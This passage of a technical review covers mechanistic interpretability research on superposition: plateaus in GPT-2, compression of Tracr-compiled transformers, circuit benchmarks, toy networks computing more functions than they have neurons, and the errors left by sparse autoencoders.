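
If a language model computes in superposition over many layers, something in it should suppress noise. Neurons that are off block noise, but active neurons can too. For example, the function ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is flat above 1, where both of its neurons are on. Counting how many neurons are off is therefore not a good test of whether a model suppresses noise. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, about 20 percent of the neurons are active at a time, far more than in the hand-built network, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 suppresses less noise.

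A more direct test is to change an activation vector slightly and see whether the output changes. With the staircase function, moving a value from 1 to 1.2 has no effect, but moving it to 1.5 does. If the network corrects errors in this way, there should be a plateau around each real activation vector, where small changes barely affect the output.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for such plateaus in the smallest version of GPT-2. They gave the model sequences of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), changed the last token's residual stream near the start of the network, and measured the effect on a late layer or on the predicted next token. Hänni and colleagues report that these experiments found plateaus, and call them "weak evidence" for error correction.

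A ReLU network divides its input space into many pieces, called polytopes, and is linear within each one. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) found that the plateaus, where the output is nearly constant, appear to be much larger than these polytopes. Linearity within a polytope therefore does not fully explain the plateaus, and something in the network must keep the output nearly constant across many polytopes.

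But a network's tolerance of small errors need not have anything to do with superposition. A well-trained model should give similar outputs for inputs that differ in unimportant ways. If it also reads features along particular directions, small changes to an activation will usually leave its decisions the same. This can also happen in a network with a separate neuron for every feature. For example, a neuron computing ReLU(x − 1/2) outputs zero whenever x is below 1/2, so noise that keeps x below 1/2 has no effect, whether it comes from interference or from an experimenter.

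A test with artificial activations also gives reason for caution. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. If the latents were the model's true features and error correction caused the plateaus, a realistic combination of latents should have a plateau around it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built such combinations and found that they lacked the plateaus seen around real activations, although they resembled real activations in a separate test of sensitivity. Adding together plausible feature directions therefore isn't enough to produce a plateau. Error correction could still cause the plateaus around real activations, since the latents may not be the features the model uses, or the combinations may have been unrealistic in some other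 way.

Heimersheim and Mendel also tested whether GPT-2 is more sensitive to some directions than to others. If the model suppresses noise but still responds to features, a step towards a feature should affect the output more than a random step of the same size. The result depends heavily on what counts as a random step. Lee (2024) found that the comparison directions in two of the original experiments were flawed. Calculating them involved subtracting the original activation, so a step in such a direction partly removes that activation as well as adding noise.

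Earlier work had found that the errors made by sparse autoencoders changed GPT-2's predictions by a surprisingly large amount. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced an improved baseline, against which the effect was no longer unusual. The effect of moving along a latent's direction also depended on how sparse the autoencoder was. Measured sensitivity therefore depends on the baseline and the autoencoder as well as the model.

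A 2025 follow-up, *Activation plateaus*, investigates what causes the plateaus. It reports that when the activations from one input are gradually replaced with those from another, the activations in later layers barely change for most of the way and then change suddenly. It treats this as a learned nonlinearity, which is compatible with error correction but doesn't require it.

Telling the explanations apart requires showing that the model removes interference between features, not just that it ignores small changes. This means measuring the error in each layer to see whether it shrinks, which requires knowing the true feature values. Nobody has a complete list of GPT-2's features, but for a network compiled from a known program, the true values are available at every layer.

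## What happens when a transformer with known workings is compressed?

Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of working transformers. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) use it to build networks in which every coordinate has a known meaning, and then compress two of them. The wide network described in the earlier sections actually exists here, so we can check what happens to each of its features.

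### From a program to weights

A transformer keeps one residual stream vector for each position in its input. Its MLP layers are ordinary ReLU layers that act on each position separately. Its attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention layer scores the other positions, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies over a weighted average of information from those positions.

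The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. It has one type of instruction for each type of transformer layer. Elementwise instructions correspond to MLP layers and calculate something at every position. Select-aggregate instructions correspond to attention layers: they pick out the positions that meet a condition and average a value over them.

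Tracr first determines which values each variable in the program can take. It then translates each instruction into hand-designed weights and arranges the results in layers. Each variable has its own coordinates in the residual stream throughout the network, at right angles to those of every other variable. A numerical variable is stored as a number in one coordinate. A categorical variable uses a one-hot code, with one coordinate per possible value, set to 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest.

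The main example is a program that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first marks each "x" with a variable called is_x, then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one. For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the current letter, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and the answer.

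### One matrix for every layer

To compress the network from m dimensions to n, Lindner and colleagues use a single n-by-m matrix C for all the layers. Each layer reads the stream through the transpose of C and writes its output back through C:

$$a_{l+1} = a_l + C\,g_l(C^{\top}a_l),$$

where $a_l$ is the compressed stream before layer l and $g_l$ is the original layer. All the original weights are frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only C. With m = 14 and n = 6, that is 84 numbers.

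If the stream holds Cx, the layer receives $C^{\top}Cx = Rx$, so the interference pattern is the same at every layer. One can multiply C and its transpose into the neighboring weights in advance, as with the compressed weight matrices described earlier. The experiment compresses only the stream between layers, and the MLP layers keep all of their original neurons. It therefore tests whether a multi-step program still works despite interference, but not whether a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons.

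Attention is especially sensitive to interference in these networks. Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100 by default, so softmax gives almost all the weight to the selected positions. If interference raises one position's score by 0.05 before this multiplication, that position's weight grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, relative to the others. The letter-counting program needs equal weights on the selected positions. An error that is the same for every position cancels out, so C can still work if it makes the errors nearly equal across positions.

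C is trained to minimize the average of two terms over input sequences s:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \text{loss}\big(f(s), \hat f_C(s)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_{l}\big\|h_l(s) - \hat h_{C,l}(s)\big\|^2.$$

The first loss term compares the final output of the compiled network, f, with that of the compressed one. It is a squared error for numerical outputs and a cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, for categorical ones. The second term compares the output vectors h of the two networks at every layer, to keep the compressed network using the original algorithm. Lindner and colleagues weight the terms equally and report that other weightings gave similar results.

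### Counting letters in six dimensions

The letter-counting network could shrink from 14 dimensions to about 6 and still do the task essentially as well as before. Below that, its performance got worse. Lindner and colleagues show the matrix R for a version with 8 dimensions:

| Variables | What happened at 8 dimensions |
|---|---|
| The answer, is_x, and the input coordinate for "x" | Mostly kept their own dimensions, though the last two partly overlapped |
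| The input coordinates for "a", "b" and "c" | Dropped |
| The coordinates for position | Kept in overlapping directions |

The dropped letters don't affect the answer, because the program only checks whether a letter is "x". The position coordinates can overlap fairly safely because only one is active at a time. is_x overlaps with the input coordinate for "x" because the two carry the same information once the first MLP layer has filled in is_x. Programs that calculate one variable from another routinely produce such pairs, which don't occur in toy models with independent features.

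Both kinds of compression from the first section therefore appear in one small network. Dropping three letters accounts for only 3 of the 8 dimensions saved at n = 6, so the other 5 must come from sharing directions or dropping other coordinates.

Principal component analysis (PCA) with 8 components did not separate the needed variables from the unneeded ones in this way. PCA ranks directions by variance, regardless of whether a later layer reads them. If the four letters are equally common, the useless coordinate for "a" has a variance of 0.19. The answer, averaged over the first four letters, has a variance of about 0.10, so PCA ranks the answer lower.

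### Sorting with a different code

The second program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For each number, it counts how many numbers in the list are no larger, which gives that number's position in the sorted list. An attention layer then moves each number to its position.

The compressed sorting network got nearly every answer right. But when Lindner and colleagues compared its layer outputs with those of the compiled network, the average cosine similarity stayed at around 0.8 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction).

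The cosine alone isn't enough to tell what changed. Suppose a layer's output has five entries of equal size. If four survive perfectly and the fifth moves to an unrelated direction, the network has replaced one variable and the cosine is 0.8. The cosine is also 0.8 if the network keeps all five variables but interference adds unrelated noise three quarters as large as the signal.

Lindner and colleagues inspected the layers one at a time and found that most of the error came from the target position. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot code, but the compressed network stored it in a single dimension, apparently as a number. The per-layer loss penalizes this change, but a number needs far fewer dimensions than a one-hot code, which is presumably why the change arose in training anyway.

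This explanation seems incomplete. In the sorting program, each output position attends to the number whose target matches it. Attention scores are linear in the activations of the attended position. If those activations varied along only one dimension, the highest score would always go to the largest or smallest target, never one in the middle. So the attention layer must also use something else, perhaps the values being sorted, which are still in the residual stream.

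A correct output does not show that a network has kept its original computation. Here only one matrix could change and the loss rewarded agreement at every layer, yet the network learned a code that nobody had programmed. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, since the compiler's labels no longer describe exactly what the network does. They also see it as a chance to find out which codes networks tend to use.

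### Other ways to set up the compression

Lindner and colleagues mention several alternatives, and describe a tradeoff between giving the network more freedom and holding it to the original computation.

One option is to use a different matrix in each layer. Separate matrices for writing would change little, because a Tracr network normally writes each variable in only one layer, so the columns that the layers use could be collected into one shared matrix. Separate matrices for reading would help more, because each layer could read its own inputs accurately and tolerate large errors on variables that it ignores.

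Another option is to untie the maps, so that the reading matrix D need not be the transpose of C. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With tied maps, the second feature adds 0.6 of its value to the reading of the first. An untied map can read the first feature along (1, −0.75), which still gives 1 for the first feature but 0 for the second. Untied maps can't remove all interference when there are more features than dimensions, but they can reduce it in the readings that matter most.

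The third choice is whether to train the original weights too. The model could then adapt to the interference, for example by raising a threshold. It could also learn a different algorithm, so this option needs a stronger check than comparing outputs.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) changed the reading step instead. They compressed Tracr networks for reversing and sorting sequences, and applied a ReLU to the readings, as in the 2022 toy model, giving ReLU(CᵀCx). Unlike the linear version, this step can't be multiplied into the next layer's weights.

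To measure superposition, Bereska and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and calculated

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is latent i's share of the total activation. If ten latents have equal shares, F is 10. They call F the number of effective features and count a layer as superposed when F is larger than n.

The reversal network started with 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features, and the sorting network had about 10. Most of the original width was therefore redundant. As the networks got narrower, the number of effective features (F) never rose above the number of dimensions (n). Once the width fell below the original number of effective features, F fell with it and performance soon collapsed.

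Bereska and colleagues think the collapse happened because the features aren't sparse. In the letter-counting program, for example, the final stream on an "x" has five nonzero coordinates out of 14: the letter, its position, the constant, is_x and the answer. That is far too many for the constructions in earlier sections. But the density comes partly from the tiny alphabet. With 1,000 possible letters, the same program would have five nonzero coordinates out of about 1,000. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about algorithms in general, and Bereska and colleagues describe these experiments as exploratory.

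### Checking that the algorithm survives

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that Tracr's linear compression leaves the network's structure unchanged, including components that are entirely zero. They instead train a new transformer to carry out the same program. Their collection has 85 networks based on Tracr programs and one based on a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2.

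Their training method relies on interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs and copies one component's activations from the second run into the first. It then makes the same swap at the matching step of the program. If the component performs that step, the network and the program should give the same output. Training rewards this agreement as well as correct answers.

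A network can agree on the matched components and still use components outside the intended circuit to produce its answer, as Gupta and colleagues found in networks trained this way. Their stricter version of the training also swaps the activations of those outside components and penalizes any change in the output. They trained each of the 16 networks in their main evaluation until it passed both tests on every validation example.

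Gupta and colleagues then replaced components' activations with their average, which affected the output only if the component was in the circuit. Replacing them with zeros also affected the output for some components outside the circuit. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but say that many researchers consider the zero test unreliable. A component that always outputs the same vector would pass the first two tests but could still fail the zero test, since later layers may depend on that vector.

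Another possible loophole is that two spare attention heads could both carry a copy of some value, so that swapping either one alone changes nothing. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, therefore swap a random subset of the unused components at each step, including each with probability 1/2. They used this method to train several circuits into one transformer, with all the circuits passing through the same MLP layer. They hoped the layer's neurons would each serve several tasks, but did not have time to check.

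All these tests treat an attention head or an MLP layer as a single unit, so they can miss the change seen in the sorting network. If an MLP layer outputs the target position as a number instead of a one-hot code, swapping its whole output still swaps the target position, and the result can match the program perfectly. The network still follows the same steps but no longer has the original one-hot features, so whether it has kept the algorithm depends on which of the two one wants to study.

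Comparing representations can detect this kind of change. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two count. For each program, they used the method of Gupta and colleagues to make 100 variants with different weights and architectures, all at least 96 percent accurate.

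The similarity score is based on how well a linear map can turn either network's activations into the other's. It is 0 if a network is always closer to a variant of itself than to the other network, and 1 if this is true only half the time. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, but sorting programs scored only 0.01 with counting programs, even though all of them do the same task.

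A linear map can turn a one-hot position into a number but, with three or more positions, cannot turn the number back into a one-hot code. A two-way comparison should therefore detect the change in the sorting network but not a rotation of the stream. The test still requires variants that share an algorithm, and the interventions that produce them have the limits described above.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) intervenes on individual directions, which are finer units than whole components. It compiles two programs with the same outputs and measures how well a candidate pair of directions in the residual stream predicts the effect of removing parts of the computation. For comparison, it also tests every incorrect pair of named directions and 500 random pairs. The set of input sequences is deliberately small, and the networks are not compressed, so it is not yet known how well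 the method works when the directions overlap.

One could also try to recover a program from the compressed network and compare it with the original program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a transformer like GPT-2 has an equivalent program in a variant of RASP. The residual stream at each layer is then a fixed linear function of the program's variables, as in a = Cx. But the proof can use a separate variable for every path through the attention heads. Four layers of four heads give up to 625 such paths from the input alone, so the recovered program could be much longer than the original.

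## Do networks learn such compressed computation in training?

People designed the weights in the constructions above, and Lindner and colleagues compressed only the stream between the layers of their Tracr networks. Neither case shows whether gradient descent, starting from random weights, would learn to compute more functions than a layer has neurons. Much of the evidence on this question comes from a dispute over one small network.

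### Fifty neurons for a hundred ReLUs

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix E writes the features into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from the stream and add their outputs to it, and the transpose of E reads out the result. The final stream still contains the inputs, so the target for a feature with value x is x + ReLU(x).

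The obvious solution gives one neuron each to 50 features and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, it causes no error if it is negative, which happens half the time, and an average squared error of 1/3 if it is positive. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and its weights didn't favor any particular 50 features.

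Braun and colleagues built the network to test a method for splitting a trained network's weights into components that each do one job. The method found a component for each of the 100 features. They still doubted that the network was performing computation in superposition, because they suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than it should. So they used a separate term, compressed computation, for a layer that performs more computations than it has neurons.

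### The residual stream changes the task

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, by Jai Bhagat and colleagues, traces the advantage to the residual stream. Let C hold the combined weights from the features to the neurons, and let D hold the combined weights from the neurons to the outputs. The network computes

$$E^{\top}E\,x + D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Cx),$$

and its target is x + ReLU(x). Moving the first term to the other side shows what the neurons have to do:

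$$D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Cx) \approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^{\top}E.$$

The read-back matrix EᵀE has ones on its diagonal and random overlaps of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, everywhere else. So the neurons have to cancel the interference in the stream as well as compute the ReLUs, and Mx mixes the other features into each feature's target.

Adding a term Mx to the target ReLU(x) can lower the loss, even though it gives the network more to compute. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on ReLU(x) + Mx. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat a loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. With random entries of standard deviation σ in M, the loss fell as σ increased to about 0.03 and rose beyond that.

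When a network trained with mixing continued training on clean targets, its loss immediately returned to the naive level. This suggests that the mixing did not just help training find a good solution that would also work without it.

Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs, without reported seeds or error bars. The baseline of 0.0833 is the naive loss for clean targets, and Bhagat and colleagues didn't calculate the lowest loss a naive network could reach on mixed targets.

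### Why mixing lowers the loss

A short calculation supports the result without relying on those runs. If the layer did not mix features, its outputs for the 100 inputs in which one feature is 1 and the rest are 0 would form the 100-by-100 identity matrix, which has rank 100. Every output passes through 50 neurons and then a linear map, so the actual output matrix has rank at most 50, whatever the activation function is, and cannot be the identity.

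As with a linear read-back, the total squared error is then at least m − n, which is 50 here. The naive solution of ignoring 50 features has an error of exactly 50, so no layer of this kind can beat it on inputs with one active feature, however it is trained. An output bias would help only slightly, by raising the maximum rank to 51.

With mixing, the matrix should instead equal I + M. The identity stretches every direction equally, but I + M stretches some by more than 1 and others by less. The layer can keep the 50 directions with the most stretch and drop the rest, which costs less than dropping 50 average ones. For a symmetric random M and a layer that doesn't respond to negative inputs, the best possible loss is about

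$$\tfrac16\left(0.5 - 8.5\,\sigma + 150\,\sigma^2\right).$$

The first term is the error from dropping 50 average directions, and the second is how much smaller that error is when the least stretched directions are dropped instead. The third is the part of the mixing that the layer fails to reproduce. The minimum is about 0.063, at σ ≈ 0.028, which is close to the experimental results.

The trained weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' directions lay mostly in the span of the top 50 eigenvectors of M, and that the product DC preserved about 50 directions while strongly shrinking the others. C was also mostly non-negative, so single negative inputs had little effect. Each of the 50 directions involves many features, so every feature gets a similar partial response, about 70 percent of the correct strength, which explains why the network seemed to treat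 all 100 features alike.

The account is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from a factorization of M, and these weights beat the naive loss over a range of σ, but the trained network did better and had sparser ones.

They also found that networks could beat 0.0833 on clean targets when each feature was active at least about 20 percent of the time. These networks did not need superposition, because they used one neuron for each of half the features and output a roughly constant positive value for the rest, which is closer to those features' average value than zero is.

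### Squared error is the boundary case

Suppose that a layer treats all 100 features equally. It returns an active feature at a strength s, which is ideally 1, and leaks a little into each of the other 99 outputs. By the floor from rank, the mean squared leak is at least s²/99. If all the leaks have the same size and the loss raises each error to the power q, one active feature with value 1 costs

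$$(1-s)^q + 99\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{99}}\right)^q.$$

Ignoring half of the features gives an average loss of 0.5 whatever power the error is raised to, because the error is 1 for half of the features and 0 for the rest.

| Power q | Ignoring half of the features | Treating all equally, with the best s | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
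| 3 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

Raising small errors to a higher power makes them matter much less. With s = 0.82, each leak is about 0.08. The squares of the 99 leaks add up to 0.68, but their fourth powers add up to less than 0.005.

At exactly q = 2, the two solutions tie on inputs with one active feature. Inputs with several active features probably break the tie, because features that share neurons then interfere with one another before the ReLU.

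### Training on the fourth power

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, removes the residual connection, so M is zero, and trains on the fourth power of the error. Each of the 100 features is active with 2 percent probability, so two are active on average. The layer still has 50 neurons, without biases.

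Under squared error, this network learned half the features and ignored the rest. With every higher power of the error that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3 to 5 percent of its mean, compared with about 100 percent under squared error. These results hardly varied between ten random seeds. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times that of the trained network.

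The weights have a simple structure. The entries of C fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and the other near −0.02. The large entries connect each feature to 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron to 10 to 12 features. D is almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of C (cosine similarity 0.996), the matrix that comes closest to undoing C.

If a feature is identified by its set of neurons, moving its activity to another feature's neurons should change the output to that other feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced on its own neurons and placed them on the neurons of another. For every pair of features with the same number of neurons, the second feature then had the strongest output. The output therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on the exact pattern of activation strengths.

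They also rebuilt the network from its code and just three numbers: one value for all the large entries of C, one for all the small entries, and one scale for the pseudoinverse. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. They then replaced the learned code with designed ones:

| Code, with the three numbers refitted | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| The learned sets of neurons | 1.13 |
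| Random sets of 5 neurons | 1.90 |
| Sets of 5, with every neuron used equally often | 1.67 |
| Random sets of 5, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Sets of 5, with equal use and overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

So the particular sets that training found matter only in that they are about equally large, use the neurons evenly and overlap little. The remaining 12 or 13 percent of the loss comes from the individual values of the weights. Neurons that serve more features have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the large entries, but nobody has explained the rest.

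### A hundred functions, each too weak

The trained network returns each positive feature at about 0.81 of its true value. The calculation above gives 0.82, although the close agreement is partly luck, because real overlaps aren't all equal and several features can be active at once. Shrinking the response to an active feature also shrinks the leaks into the many inactive ones, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give this same reason for the weak outputs.

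This adds error that their comparison leaves out, because they measured each feature's squared error only on inputs where that feature was positive. The network did far better than the naive solution on that measure, which excludes leaks into inactive outputs. If those leaks are counted, the rank argument applies, and at a strength of 0.81 the total squared error for one active feature is at least 0.69, compared with an average of 0.5 for the naive solution.

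The network therefore computes 100 functions with 50 neurons only if we accept many small errors. This standard seems reasonable, since a later layer with a threshold could filter out leaks of 0.08 but could not recover a feature that the layer had dropped. It is also closer to the ε-linear representation that the designed networks need, because a fourth-power loss penalizes the largest errors most.

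The compression is only twofold, and the inputs in the main experiment are uncompressed. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compressed the 100 input features into 50 dimensions, the errors were less even, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the mean. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the standard deviation was 6 percent of the mean. They didn't check whether these networks used the same kind of code.

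### A network that learned a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code in a network trained on a different task. The network received a few tokens, each at a random positive strength, from a vocabulary with many more tokens than its residual stream had dimensions. Its target output gave those tokens equal probability and all others none. Training minimized the difference between the network's output distribution and this target, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

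A Bloom filter is a data structure that records a set of items by switching on a few bits for each. It reports an item as present if all of that item's bits are on. It never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes reports an absent item because other items have switched on all of its bits.

The trained network gave each token a small, apparently random set of neurons, and the weights into and out of the hidden layer used exactly the same sets. When several active tokens shared a neuron, their strengths added up, but the layer clamped the sum, so the neuron's output mostly indicated whether any active token used it. On rare inputs, the active tokens' sets together included every neuron in an absent token's set, and the network gave that token about as much probability as the active ones.

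These errors are large but rare, whereas the fourth-power network makes small errors on nearly every input. Across the whole vocabulary, the tokens' sets of neurons should overlap little, but contrary to the usual advice, tokens that are active together should share as many neurons as possible. They then cover fewer neurons, so fewer false tokens have sets that fit entirely within the covered neurons.

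The rank argument doesn't limit this network in the same way. The network applies a softmax after the last linear map, and the softmax can suppress thousands of slightly lower outputs. Gibson can explain why false tokens are rare, but not why the real ones have nearly equal probabilities.

### Networks trained on ANDs

Computing a ReLU or detecting a token involves one feature at a time. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to combine features, with a single output that should be 1 if at least one AND from a fixed list is true. Two of the three had designed the construction that sends both inputs of each AND to its own set of neurons, and they wanted to know whether training would find it.

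In one example, 16 inputs form eight pairs and the layer has 16 neurons. The two inputs in each pair had nearly identical weights on the neurons that push the output up. Inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, both had positive weights on the same six neurons, while inputs 3 and 4, which don't, shared only two. The neurons that push the output up had negative biases, so each responds strongly only when two of its inputs are active.

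The other neurons lower the output and have no counterpart in the designed network. The two inputs of a pair tend to have weights of opposite sign on these neurons, so they cancel when both are active. When only one is active, the neuron fires and lowers the output. This lets a network reject inputs 3 and 4 even though they share two neurons.

The pattern was clear enough for Adler and colleagues to read the formula from the weights. They matched each input with the other input whose first-layer weights were most similar in absolute value. This recovered nearly every pair when the network had trained on enough data to generalize well.

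They also tested how many ANDs would fit, this time with four inputs per AND and 32 inputs in total. About half of the neurons push the output up, and about half of their weights are positive. If n neurons read m inputs, that leaves about nm/4 positive weights. Each AND needs four of them on a neuron to use that neuron in its code, so m′ ANDs get on average at most about

$$\frac{nm}{16\,m'}$$

neurons each, ignoring overlaps. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs this is 2, and the trained networks reached almost exactly that. Errors began to appear at about this point for layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons, when there were as many ANDs as neurons. Adler and colleagues accept that these networks don't really compute in superposition, since they fail just where it would begin.

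In the first example, training produced overlapping codes even though the network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, enough for each AND to have its own. Shared neurons therefore don't by themselves show that a network had too few neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping solutions because there are many more of them.

### Every AND at once

*Compressed Computation*, by Adam Newgas, trains networks on the universal AND, which means computing the AND of every pair of inputs. There are 100 uncompressed inputs, with three active at a time, which makes 4,950 pairs. A layer, usually of 1,000 neurons, feeds a trained linear readout for each pair.

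The designed network for this task uses weights of 1 and 0. The trained one also used two values, but typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their outputs are:

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both weights negative |
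|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the averages of the two outer groups, subtracting those of the two middle groups, and multiplying by 4 gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Every neuron contributes to every AND, and averaging over hundreds of neurons reduces the noise from the third active input.

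Newgas estimates that this dense circuit has a lower error than the designed sparse one when k is below √n/log²m. But with 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs that limit is about 1.5, ignoring constant factors, so the estimate doesn't explain why training produced the dense circuit at k = 3. The designed network isn't sparse at this size either, since its formula connects each neuron to two thirds of the inputs. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas used in training, may be a better explanation because it favors spreading a computation over many neurons. The circuit stayed dense even when there were enough neurons to compute each AND with a separate one.

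Training may also have contributed little to the first layer. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the readouts, the readouts formed a similar pattern, and learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. This agrees with the theorem that random layers make every AND readable. When ten or more inputs were active, the networks tended not to compute ANDs, especially if the layer had no more neurons than inputs. Some networks output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, and in others the first layer stayed near its starting values.

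The choice of loss mattered here too. With two active inputs, exactly one of the 4,950 ANDs is true, so by the rank argument 1,000 neurons could remove only about a fifth of the plain squared error. Newgas instead weighted the errors so that the three groups of pairs, those with two, one and no active inputs, counted equally. Small errors on thousands of false ANDs then added little to the loss compared with missing a true one.

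### How close training comes to the designs

Whether a network learns to share neurons depends heavily on how much the loss penalizes one missed output relative to many small leaks. Raising the error to the fourth power and Newgas's weighting both increase the relative penalty for the miss. A nonlinearity after the last linear map, such as the ReLU in the 2022 toy autoencoder, has a similar effect even under squared error, because it can remove the leaks before the loss is computed.

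Input sparsity also matters. The networks that computed more functions than they had neurons did so when about two or three of 100 features were active, and Newgas's networks switched to simpler solutions on denser inputs. Adler and colleagues used denser inputs, with four to six of 32 active in the capacity tests, and they note that a network can fit many more two-input clauses than four-input clauses.

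The fourth-power network's code is the closest match to the designed weights. It resembles the sparse random sets of Hänni and colleagues, and the network performs about as well when a designed code replaces it. But this network handles each feature separately. Newgas's networks combine features, using dense weights and a separate readout for each result. The networks of Adler and colleagues combine features only while they have enough neurons.

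None of these networks has to perform all the steps of a designed layer, which takes compressed features, combines them into more new features than it has neurons, and encodes the results in a form the next layer can use. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether a deeper network would learn to share neurons at every layer, and whether it would develop anything like an error correction layer.

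## How much error do interpretability methods leave in language models?

Researchers have to estimate a language model's features and compression map C from the activations alone. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns its own encoder and decoder maps.

### Learned pairs of maps

From an activation vector a, a sparse autoencoder calculates a list z of latent values, usually many more than the n dimensions, and then an estimate â of the activation:

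$$z = \sigma\big(\hat D(a - b) + b'\big), \qquad \hat a = \hat C z + b,$$

where b and b′ are learned biases and σ is a nonlinearity that leaves most latents at zero. The matrix D̂ estimates the feature values, and the columns of Ĉ estimate the feature directions. The usual names can confuse, because the "encoder" does the decompression and the "decoder" compresses the result back to n numbers.

Training minimizes the squared difference between a and â while keeping z sparse. Some versions penalize the sum of the latents. TopK versions keep only the k largest, and JumpReLU versions set each latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned cutoff.

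This test is much weaker than the ones in earlier sections because it compares activations instead of feature values. For example, suppose each coordinate aᵢ gets two latents, ReLU(aᵢ) and ReLU(−aᵢ). These 2n latents reproduce every activation exactly, with at most n of them active, but give no information about the features. A small reconstruction error is informative only when far fewer than n latents are active.

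A transcoder applies the same idea to a layer's computation, using a wide list of sparse latents to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers can then replace the MLP's neurons, which often serve many features each, with units that are easier to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2, which provides both tools for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

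### Where the error comes from

Even a dictionary with the correct directions can leave an error, because interference between features makes the encoder's estimates of their values inaccurate. The exact values would reproduce the activation perfectly, however much the directions overlap. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, an encoder that estimates each active feature with one linear map and ignores the inactive ones would leave about 1 percent of the variance unexplained with 10 active features, and about 10 percent with 100.

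Other errors come from features that the dictionary lacks. If a missing feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the rest, projecting the activation onto that direction estimates the feature's value. A linear map of the activation can therefore predict the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fitted such maps for existing dictionaries of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The maps predicted 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, averaged over coordinates.

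In the middle layers that Shi and colleagues studied most closely, wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less error that a linear predictor could predict, and the rest of the error stayed about the same size. This suggests that the predictable part contains the missing features. New autoencoders also reconstructed the predictable part better than the rest. But Shi and colleagues caution that predictable structure may not consist of interpretable features, and that the split depends on the choice of a linear predictor.

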